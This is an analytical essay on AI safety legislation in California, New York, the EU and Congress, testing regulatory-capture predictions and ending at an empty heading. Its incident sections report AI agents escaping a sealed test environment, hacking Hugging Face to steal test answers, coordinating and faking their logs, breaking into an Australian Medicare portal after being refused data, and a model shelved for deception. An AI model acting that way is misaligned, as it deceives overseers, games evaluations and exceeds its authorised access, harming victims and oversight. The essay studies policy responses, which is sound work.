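Investors, start-ups and some academics said California's SB 1047 would crush small companies and discourage developers from releasing models for anyone to download. State Senator Scott Wiener responded by limiting the bill to models that cost over $100 million to train, and to modified versions on which a developer had spent at least $10 million. These changes exempted small rivals, which is the opposite of what classical capture theory predicts.

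Anthropic asked for different changes, as it thought the state should judge developers mainly by results instead of dictating precautions before anything had gone wrong. In August Wiener removed the new office, leaving a smaller board, and replaced the criminal penalty for false statements with civil ones. Developers would have to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" of safety. The attorney general could no longer seek penalties for careless practices before they had caused harm or an imminent threat. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

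OpenAI, Google and Meta still objected. OpenAI said the bill would slow progress, might drive companies out of California, and dealt with a matter for the federal government. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* describes much of the industry as fighting even baseline documentation and review requirements as hard as it could, which understates what the bill required. The final version also forbade developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required annual outside audits from 2026.

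Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He said that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might be just as dangerous. The bill exempted smaller models because start-ups had complained, and the governor then cited that exemption as a reason to reject the whole bill. He may have believed this argument, but if he wanted broader protection, he could have asked for a broader bill, and the veto left developers with no new duties.

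Twelve days earlier, Newsom had signed two bills backed by the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, to protect performers from unauthorised digital copies. The signings fit Tabarrok's prediction about organised groups well, but the union had also supported SB 1047, so the actors did not win by opposing that bill.

### Two laws that mostly require disclosure

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was expanded and later narrowed. In early 2025 it contained only whistleblower protections and plans for a public computing cluster. A group of experts appointed by Newsom then recommended more transparency from AI developers. In July Wiener added requirements to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and, from 2030, undergo outside audits.

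Legislators removed the audit requirement from California's SB 53 before the final vote. Late amendments also limited the heaviest duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September. OpenAI had urged Governor Newsom to treat companies that followed European or federal safety arrangements as complying with California's rules. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed an earlier AI safety bill, SB 1047.

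The law sets specific requirements on misalignment. Developers must explain how they assess the risk that a model will evade their control. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around their monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter than the one Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December. The bill, sponsored by Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, had prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring 100 people or causing $1 billion of damage. After technology companies and investors lobbied against it, Hochul proposed replacing most of the text with that of California's law. She signed the bill after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the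 prohibition. The final law kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than California's, 72 hours instead of 15 days, and added an office to oversee developers. Hochul said the aim was a common standard for the two states.

| Text | Prohibited releasing models with an unreasonable risk? | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | Yes | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, 30% for repeat violations |
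| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Yes | $10m, $30m for repeat violations |
| SB 53, as signed | No | $1m per violation |
| RAISE Act, as amended | No | $1m, $3m for repeat violations |

A common standard saves companies money, and preferring one would have been reasonable even without lobbying, but Hochul could have matched California's reporting forms and definitions while keeping New York's prohibition. The governors removed or blocked the provisions that would have let a state stop a dangerous release, and both had reason to fear that large employers would move elsewhere. This fits corrosive capture better than it fits anything in Tabarrok's essay.

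### Overriding the states

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The bill contained no federal safety rules to replace them. Supporters said small companies could not comply with 50 different sets of rules. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, objected that AI was advancing too fast for a ten-year ban and asked for a national transparency standard instead, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*.

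Tennessee, the home state of Senator Marsha Blackburn, had a law protecting musicians' voices from AI imitation. Blackburn negotiated a shorter ban on state AI laws, with exceptions for children's safety and for people's names and likenesses, but then decided that the exceptions were inadequate. The Senate removed the ban from the bill by 99 votes to 1.

The concerns that Tabarrok considered a distraction therefore helped save the states' power to regulate catastrophic risk. Safety advocates were unlikely to win 99 votes without allies who cared about songwriters and children, and pre-emption threatened all of these groups. A coalition against a bad rule can benefit from other groups' selfishness, as Yandle's Baptists can.

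Congress declined to add pre-emption of state AI laws to a defence bill later in 2025. In December President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge those laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws his administration considered onerous. The White House's 2026 legislative proposal would override state laws without creating a new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026).

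Supporters of pre-emption have since made more concessions. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed pre-emption for three years instead of ten, although a safety group told Roll Call that their draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July, would require independent evaluators to assess developers' models and practices for catastrophic risk.

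### Europe's rules for general-purpose models

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, regulated AI by its use and had no rules for general-purpose models. Members of the European Parliament added duties for developers of such models in 2023, after ChatGPT made them well known. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that legislators did not adapt the definition of a serious incident to these models, so the definition still fits finished products better.

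In November 2023 the French, German and Italian governments opposed binding rules for these models and proposed codes of conduct instead. They said they wanted to regulate uses, not the technology itself, and to protect Europe's ability to compete. The French start-up Mistral had lobbied against the rules, with help from a former French digital minister who held shares in it. The rules would also have applied to Mistral's much larger American rivals.

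The December compromise set two levels of duties. Almost all developers of general-purpose models must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, which authors, musicians and publishers had wanted. Developers of the most capable models, normally those trained with more than 10^25 operations, must also test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. Models that anyone can download and modify are exempt from some duties, unless they are among the most capable.

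The creative industries obtained some rules, which supplement the safety rules rather than replace them. The European Parliament approved the AI Act on 13 March 2024. The Act's preamble lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks, along with models that copy themselves.

In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the rules for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. Legislators later postponed only the rules for high-risk systems, which would have applied to thousands of European businesses. The safety duties for the most capable models, which were not postponed, fall on a few companies, most of them American. Public choice theory explains this outcome very well, but the rules on misalignment survived, the reverse of what Tabarrok expected.

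### Anthropic's draft federal bill

Anthropic published a framework for federal legislation in June 2026. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, said the government should require tests for risks including loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The framework proposed a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to developers, so that companies could not choose the most lenient, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Under the framework, federal law would override state law only if it was at least as strict. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* said that any pre-emption should be "surgical".

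In October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had shown to congressional offices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft allowed the government to block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Developers could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

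The harshest critics were people who wanted regulation. Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The draft would also have overridden the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, and barred state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

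To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety rules, noted that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

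Suppose a model is worth $5 billion to its developer and users but has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. Blocking it would cost $5 billion and prevent an expected loss of $10 billion. A court that considered only the factors in the draft would count the $5 billion but not the $10 billion. Judges might correct this themselves, but they might also decide that a 1 per cent risk is not imminent. The procedure suits misuse better than misalignment, because police or intelligence agencies may find evidence of a planned attack, while there may be little warning that a misaligned model is about to cause harm.

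Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said that congressional offices had wanted to see the framework as a bill, and that the risk thresholds came from California law. He pointed out that national rules already override state ones on nuclear safety and some medical devices, and that the draft left states free to protect children and whistleblowers and did not remove companies' liability. He also said that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any AI law that did not constrain regulation somewhere.

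Cimino justified the court procedure by saying that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse. This is a public choice argument, and Anthropic had some grounds for it. Hashim describes the company as the target of a capricious executive branch, and Mowshowitz thinks the government's earlier action against its Fable 5 model was terribly ad hoc. However, Mowshowitz would let officials take a model down first and make them justify it in court quickly afterwards. This would limit abuse without leaving a dangerous model available during the court case. He points out that workplace safety law, which Cimino gave as a comparison, already allows emergency orders without notice.

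Anthropic promised to revise the draft, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Cimino conceded that the wording on pre-emption was not precise enough. In December, Amodei said he had not read the text and that his team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026).

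OpenAI's federal proposal has a similar imbalance. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the proposal specified pre-emption far more fully than the methods, thresholds and assessors needed to make the rules work. This may reflect self-interest, since a company gains from pre-emption immediately, while detailed tests could block a product launch. There is also an innocent explanation. Any competent lawyer can draft a pre-emption clause, but nobody yet knows how to measure some of the risks.

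### Amodei's proposals and the charge of capture

By November Amodei was asking for much more than the draft had contained. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) proposed legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and a slower pace at the frontier. One version of the speed limit would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build the next one. Amodei wrote that federal law should mainly be a floor, with states free to go further in most areas, and that compliance should not protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agreed on both points (*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026).

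Amodei's stated reason is that development needs to slow down enough for safety work to keep up. He opposes a complete pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026).

The waiting period would not obviously help Anthropic, although the motive Sacks points to is plausible, since a leading company might like everyone to stop where they are. Suppose one developer is four months ahead of its nearest rival and has to wait three months after a breakthrough. Its lead shrinks to one month, then returns to four when the rival makes the same breakthrough and has to wait too. The leader gains nothing on its rival and sells its better model three months later. The cost of evaluators could be a bigger burden for a smaller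 frontier developer, but start-ups far behind the frontier would face few of these rules. Amodei also asked the Senate for AI regulation in July 2023, when his company was much smaller.

Critics who want strict regulation have a different complaint about Amodei. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself. He notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. Sacks and Karpf both distrust a company that proposes its own rules, but Sacks's remedy would leave the company with fewer rules, while Karpf would have someone else write them.

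Companies that try to slow down without a law can also face antitrust suits. The Associated Press reported that in September subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for talks about safety, while Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but wanted clearer guidance from regulators.

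The subscribers' theory has some basis, since a cartel might want an agreement to release better products more slowly, and such an agreement would hurt customers whether or not it made anyone safer. Yet a letter on the New York State Assembly (2026) website that same month urged the developers to negotiate such an agreement, with outside verification, because legislation might come too late. American antitrust law generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for a rule, even one that limits competition. Developers therefore have a reason to seek a slowdown through legislation, though doing so exposes them to accusations of regulatory capture.

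Safety work can also help companies avoid rules. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) examines privacy tools, bias controls, evaluations and alignment techniques as "mechanisms of legal influence", in addition to any technical good they do. For example, a company that trains its models on synthetic data may argue that laws on personal data no longer apply. A developer that designs the standard test for deception has a good chance of seeing legislators adopt a test that its models already pass. Such a test can still be useful, and regulators need tests from somewhere, but they should be able to replace them. Anthropic's draft gave the Commerce Department no power to do that.

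### Scoring the predictions

The scores in the table are based on each case's texts and on what is publicly known about who asked for changes. Several are judgments that a careful reader could disagree with.

| Case | Barriers for small rivals | Weakening by industry | Diversion to other concerns | Neglect of misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 Senate hearing | Suggested, never enacted | No bill to weaken | Yes | Partly |
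| SB 1047 | No | Yes, then vetoed | No | Not in the text |
| SB 53 | No | Yes | No | No |
| RAISE Act | No | Yes | No | No |
| Federal pre-emption | No | Attempted | Yes, which saved state laws | Yes in 2025, less in 2026 |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | No | Partly | Partly, on copyright | No |
| Anthropic's draft | No | Yes, by the company that wrote it | No | Partly |
| Amodei's proposals | Unclear | Too early to tell | No | No |

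The prediction that bills would be weakened was the most accurate, and the prediction that they would create barriers to competitors was the least accurate. Legislators repeatedly exempted small developers, usually because those developers or their investors had complained. This is still interest-group politics, but it differs from the usual warning that OpenAI or Anthropic will use regulation to shut out competitors.

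The cases are not independent. New York copied much of California's text, and Anthropic borrowed California's thresholds for its draft, so one decision by California's lawmakers affects three rows. All the cases are also prominent disputes about frontier models, which safety advocates follow closely. A sample that included rules on AI therapists, driverless lorries and digital actors would show much more diversion.

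### Whether misalignment was politically unthinkable

Tabarrok was wrong to claim in April 2024 that regulating misalignment was outside the Overton window for any government. Six months earlier, President Biden had ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. The order defined such models to include those that could evade human control through deception. In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration in Britain that mentioned alignment. When Tabarrok made his claim, SB 1047 was before the California Senate and the European Parliament had approved the AI Act.

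The evidence better supports a weaker version of the claim, that politicians found it fairly easy to put misalignment into definitions and reporting duties but much harder to let anyone stop a model because of it. Both American bills that would have prohibited unreasonably risky releases lost that provision or failed. The EU is an exception, since the Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model.

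Attention to the risk has also been easy to reverse. President Trump cancelled Biden's order on his first day back in office, and in 2025 his administration removed the word "safety" from the name of the government's AI institute. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes how, less than a year later, the same institute was to review powerful new models. The administration had seen what one of those models could do to computer security. This change supports the view that disbelief in the risk was a large part of the problem, although the evidence that changed officials' minds was mostly about misuse.

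In September 2026 Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The accord is voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised part of its terms as "police yourselves". The White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

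International agreements so far have the same weakness. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised to share warnings about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). As Tabarrok would expect, the countries with the most to give up stayed out, though two of the leading developers did sign.

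Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Guterres answers to no national electorate, so he has less reason than a president to ignore harm to foreigners. But he cannot make countries agree, and his term ends on 31 December 2026, long before the deadline he proposed.

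## What AI laws in force have done to safety and competition

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and has so far produced mostly paperwork. Its heaviest duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). Each must review its published safety framework every year and justify any "material modification" within 30 days, though DLA Piper (2025) notes that the law doesn't define that term. Smaller frontier developers only have to publish a shorter report when they release a model.

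Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks of this kind by mid-2024, so the law did not create them. It made them harder to abandon quietly and extended them to models that a company uses only internally. The part about models that evade control concerns misalignment, while much of the rest concerns misuse.

Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) summaries of their internal risk assessments. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page quotes the rule, which requires a summary every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer specifies. Outsiders can't check these summaries because the law exempts them and the incident reports from public records requests, according to the bill summary reproduced by the law firm Sidley. The statute, as CounselStack prints it, also requires the office to leave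 trade secrets out of its reports to the legislature and governor.

A developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek (Morrison Foerster, 2025). For any company with these duties, the maximum penalty for one violation is at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. The penalty also gives companies a reason to promise less. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, warns that many of them are quietly walking back their commitments (KQED), though competition could explain this just as well as the law.

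*California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (Stanford Law School, 2026) concluded that SB 53 provides only "disclosure of intentions", not verified compliance. It was based on the law's text and written in the law's first two weeks, but events have mostly supported it. In August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying, according to Mission Local.

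Under the more modest standard in the Carnegie report that Ziosi co-wrote, the law should generate evidence for better rules later. By that standard, California should at least have learned through the law about the first serious incident after it took effect.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks in an environment without internet access. The agents exploited an unknown software flaw to get online, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to the test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, later found that around 1,200 agents had discovered a shared message board and 700 had joined the attack. The agents also faked parts of their activity logs. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its testing.

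A state official told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why. The California, New York and Illinois laws define the same four kinds of reportable incident, and three require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth is the rule on deceptive models, which has conditions about the test setting and increased catastrophic risk.

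All these conditions must hold, and each is open to argument. If a company's lawyers gave the deception, the setting and the increased risk a 60 per cent chance each, and treated them as independent, they would put the chance that the company had to report at only 22 per cent. Arnold and Llerena also object that officials need a report to find out whether a model deceived anyone, but the duty to report depends on whether it did. The timing supports their objection, since nobody outside OpenAI could say when they wrote in July whether the agents had hidden what they were doing. METR's evidence about the logs came out in late August, after the state official had given his answer.

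METR and its partner, Redwood Research, could investigate only because OpenAI let them. Their access covered 18 days, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded. California's attorney general has since announced his own investigation.

Scott Wiener, who was running for Congress at the time, said that his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. An outside audit under the bill might have included the test environment, but nobody can know whether the auditor would have found the flaw.

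### The Medicare breach

Australia's experience shows that a reporting deadline can achieve little by itself. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and texts released in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

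| Stage | Dates | Days | What could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI records the breach | 19 June to 12 August, at the latest | 54 | Better monitoring of agents |
| OpenAI tells the agency | 12 August to 10 September | 29 | A reporting deadline |
| The prime minister's office learns | 10 to 19 September | 9 | A contact point that staff watch constantly |

If California's 15-day deadline had applied from 12 August, Australia would have heard about the breach 69 days after it happened instead of 83. New York's 72-hour deadline would have cut the delay to 57 days. Neither deadline would have shortened the longest stage, which was the time before the breach was discovered. OpenAI found it only by going back through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".

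A duty to report known incidents can discourage a company from looking for them. Arnold and Llerena similarly argue that if a company must report only what its risk assessments find, it has a reason to do fewer of them or do them badly. A reporting duty therefore needs a minimum standard for monitoring, so that companies can't avoid reporting incidents by failing to look for them.

The duty would also have to cover unreleased models and break-ins that injure nobody, and it would have to require notice that reaches the victim. OpenAI sent its notice at 2.42 am to a public tip-off inbox, and staff opened it the next afternoon. A confidential report to California's government would not have helped Australia's government. Arnold and Llerena want governments to share such reports with allies, and note that the EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission make confidentiality agreements for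 this purpose with countries outside the EU.

OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) both for the access and for its response. The Australian government's review also looked at the government's own failings. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, has about as many pages on how agencies handle incidents and secure their systems as on what AI companies should do.

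The breach gave Australian politicians a domestic victim during their own term, which Tabarrok thinks misalignment usually lacks, and they responded quickly. The government accepted 18 recommendations in November and plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). But the headline of The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) is firmer than the recommendation, which is only that the government should "consider" mandatory reporting with time limits, for misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026).

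### Europe's rules and government testers

The European Commission could not fine developers for breaking the EU's duties on general-purpose models until August 2026, a year after the duties began. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with €10 billion in revenue, the maximum is €300 million, so the incentive to comply is far stronger than in California. Most leading developers signed the EU's voluntary code of practice in 2025, but Meta refused. The code requires signatories to assess four dangers. Three mostly involve misuse (biological and other weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation), and the fourth is loss of control. The Commission has had enforcement powers for only a few months, which is too short a period to show whether the duties have made models safer.

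Government testers have a longer record. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have mostly relied on access that developers choose to give them. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that the US centre had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer. The flaws could have let an attacker take over the systems the agent was using, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The British institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI made changes in response. In these cases, testing improved products without stopping a release.

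The British institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) offers one of the few measurements of safety over time. The institute's testers got past the safeguards of every system they tried, but for one type of biological misuse, the time they needed rose from about 10 minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. Neither British nor American law had required this improvement.

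Testing for misalignment is harder because a model may behave well only during the test. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that disclosure can fix oversight of a simple criminal sentencing tool whose formula is a trade secret, but not of a model that recognises an evaluation and adjusts to it. Rost alone rated the six systems of oversight, and concedes that oversight of frontier models may be weak because institutions are badly designed, not because the models are so capable. An official who examined the model just before its release would also have been too late to prevent the Hugging Face attack, which happened during internal testing.

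### Pauses that no law required

OpenAI has done more to restrain itself than SB 53 requires. In August 2026 it said that an upcoming model, Astra, might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, and it paused some internal work until it had stronger security controls (Fortune, 2026). From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that the model fell short in alignment tests, with more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

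The September pause and the shelved release both concerned misalignment, and they are evidence against the view that companies think only about the next quarter. But the pauses came after accidents, and OpenAI decided for itself when to resume. OpenAI's sacrifice was also limited, because it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

Fear of regulation or lawsuits may explain part of this restraint. A company that cares only about money will pause if

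Δp × (D + F + R) > C

where Δp is the reduction in the chance of another accident, D is the lost business the accident would cause, F is the expected cost of fines and lawsuits, R is the expected cost of rules that politicians would pass in response, and C is the cost of pausing. Suppose a pause costs $200 million and reduces the chance of an accident by five percentage points. If D and F are $1 billion each, the pause saves only $100 million in expectation and the company carries on. If an accident would also bring rules that cost the company $4 billion, the pause saves $300 million and is worthwhile.

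A threat of regulation can therefore change behaviour even if no law passes. A federal law that overrode state rules and made new ones unlikely would lower R, which could make pauses rarer. A cost-benefit study that counted only the rules the law removed would miss this effect.

The timing fits this motive and OpenAI's stated reasons equally well. The company's September pause began within days of the Australian prime minister's office learning of the breach, and the news about GPT-6.1 Astra came out on the day of the apology. But a sincere company would also have become more cautious after several accidents. Internal records from before the breach became public would be much better evidence.

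OpenAI has also asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Tougher rules could burden its rivals, but Arnold and Llerena suggest a more innocent reason. When disclosure is voluntary, companies that disclose attract more scrutiny than those that stay silent. OpenAI had revealed its own part in the attack, so both it and the public would benefit if other companies had to be equally open.

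### What the rules cost

Joshua Levine's 2025 paper for the Cato Institute is about the opportunity cost of state AI laws, meaning the products and research that people forgo because of them. It contains no estimate of that cost. Levine cites forecasts that AI will raise world output by 2 to 10 per cent within a few years and argues that strict rules put some of that gain at risk.

To turn those forecasts into a cost, one needs

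cost = G × φ × t

where G is the yearly gain from AI, φ is the share of it that the law holds up, and t is the delay in years. If AI would add 2 to 10 per cent to a US economy of about $30 trillion, then G is between $600 billion and $3 trillion. A law that delayed 1 per cent of the gain by a year would cost $6 billion to $30 billion. A law that delayed a hundredth of 1 per cent would cost $60 million to $300 million. The answer depends almost entirely on φ, which Levine doesn't estimate and which probably differs enormously between a law on election deepfakes and one that requires approval for every new use of a model.

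Levine's measured figures compare the US with Europe. The seven largest US technology companies were worth 20 times as much as the EU's seven largest, and US start-ups attracted 165 per cent more venture capital in 2023. He blames Europe's cautious regulation for much of the gap. But the EU adopted the AI Act only in 2024, and the US already had much larger technology companies when the EU's data law took effect in 2018. Europe's smaller capital markets and many languages could explain much of the difference. The comparison can't be used to estimate what a law like SB 53 costs.

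In 2021, the European Commission forecast that the rules for high-risk systems would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of a typical €170,000 system, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking that it complied, or about 5 to 9 per cent in total. Legislators have postponed those rules, so nobody can yet compare the forecast with businesses' actual costs.

Levine wrote in 2025 that the AI Act was already discouraging developers from launching products in Europe. Apple did bring its AI features to European iPhones about five months after their American release, and Meta did withhold some of its open models from European users in 2024. But Apple blamed a competition law, and Meta mainly complained about uncertainty over data rules. Europeans lost something in both cases, and Meta's case suggests that regulation can limit access to open models, but neither is a measured effect of the AI Act.

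SB 53's revenue threshold spares small developers the largest costs, but that could change. In November the state recommended mandatory baseline standards for all AI companies and independent testing throughout a model's development, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Under these proposals, the state could also order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to build more powerful AI. An annual audit costing $2 million would take 0.02 per cent of the revenue of a $10 billion company and 10 per cent of the revenue of a $20 million start-up, so the effect on competition would depend on whether the rules really applied to small companies.

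Licensing of medical devices has not kept AI out of medicine. The FDA had authorised over 1,250 devices that use AI by early 2025, about three quarters of them in radiology, and Rost rates the agency's accountability as strong. None of the devices used generative AI, though, which could be because the agency was overcautious, good applications were lacking or the technology was not yet reliable enough.

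### How to tell whether regulation changes risk

Counting incidents would be misleading, because a good reporting law makes more of them visible. The number of known incidents is

K = d × N

where N is the true number and d is the share that comes to light. If developers have 20 incidents a year and 20 per cent become known, the public hears of four. Suppose a law reduces the true number to 15 but brings 80 per cent of them to light. The public now hears of 12, and the law appears to have tripled the danger when it has actually cut it by a quarter. The wave of disclosures in 2026 has the same ambiguity, since OpenAI went looking through old records while its agents were also becoming more capable.

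A better measure is how often models fail the same independent test, such as an attempt to escape from a sealed environment. Researchers would then compare developers that the law covers with similar ones that it doesn't:

effect = (A₁ − A₀) − (B₁ − B₀)

A₀ and A₁ are the failure rates of the covered developers before and after the law, and B₀ and B₁ are the rates of the other developers. If the first group's rate fell from 10 per cent to 6 per cent and the second group's from 10 to 8, the law's estimated effect would be two points of the first group's four-point drop. A positive result would mean that the law had raised the risk, perhaps because staff were writing reports instead of fixing safeguards.

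Finding the second group is difficult. Nearly every company that can train a frontier model earns more than $500 million, and smaller companies build weaker systems with different dangers. Comparing states doesn't help either, because a developer sells the same model in Texas as in California. The most practical alternative is to stagger when a duty takes effect for different companies or kinds of test, ideally in random order. California could do this with its independent testing, but before the new duties begin, someone would have to measure how often models fail.

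## Governments as users and builders of dangerous AI

The definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53 excludes risks from the lawful activity of the federal government, which is a very large user of AI. This exclusion fits Tabarrok's view that governments will restrict private AI while keeping its most dangerous uses for themselves. His conclusion requires both that governments keep these uses and that regulating companies makes the uses more dangerous. There is plenty of evidence for the first claim but hardly any for the second.

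### What the laws leave out

The EU's AI Act exempts AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. A company can therefore sell a targeting system to the French army without the checks that the Act will require for software that sorts job applications.

European legislators had a legal reason for this, because the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states. California had one too, since a state has very little power over the federal government. But the European Commission's first draft in 2021 exempted only military systems. National governments added the exemption for national security while negotiating the final text, which looks like officials protecting their own freedom of action.

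The exemption has limits. Providers of general-purpose models on the European market keep their safety duties even if an army is among their customers. The Act also covers police forces. It bans software that uses nothing but a profile of someone to predict whether they will commit a crime, and it lets police use live facial recognition in public only for a few purposes, such as finding kidnap victims. Tabarrok named predictive policing as a use that governments would want, so in this case legislators restricted the state itself. However, a government that wants to escape these limits has a reason to classify a surveillance programme as national security.

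The United States has similar exemptions. The Defense Department does not have to file the inventory of AI uses that other agencies submit, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress. The White House's rules on agencies' use of AI do not cover national security systems. A Pentagon directive requires human judgment over the use of force, but it does not ban autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking Congress.

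### Anthropic's refusal

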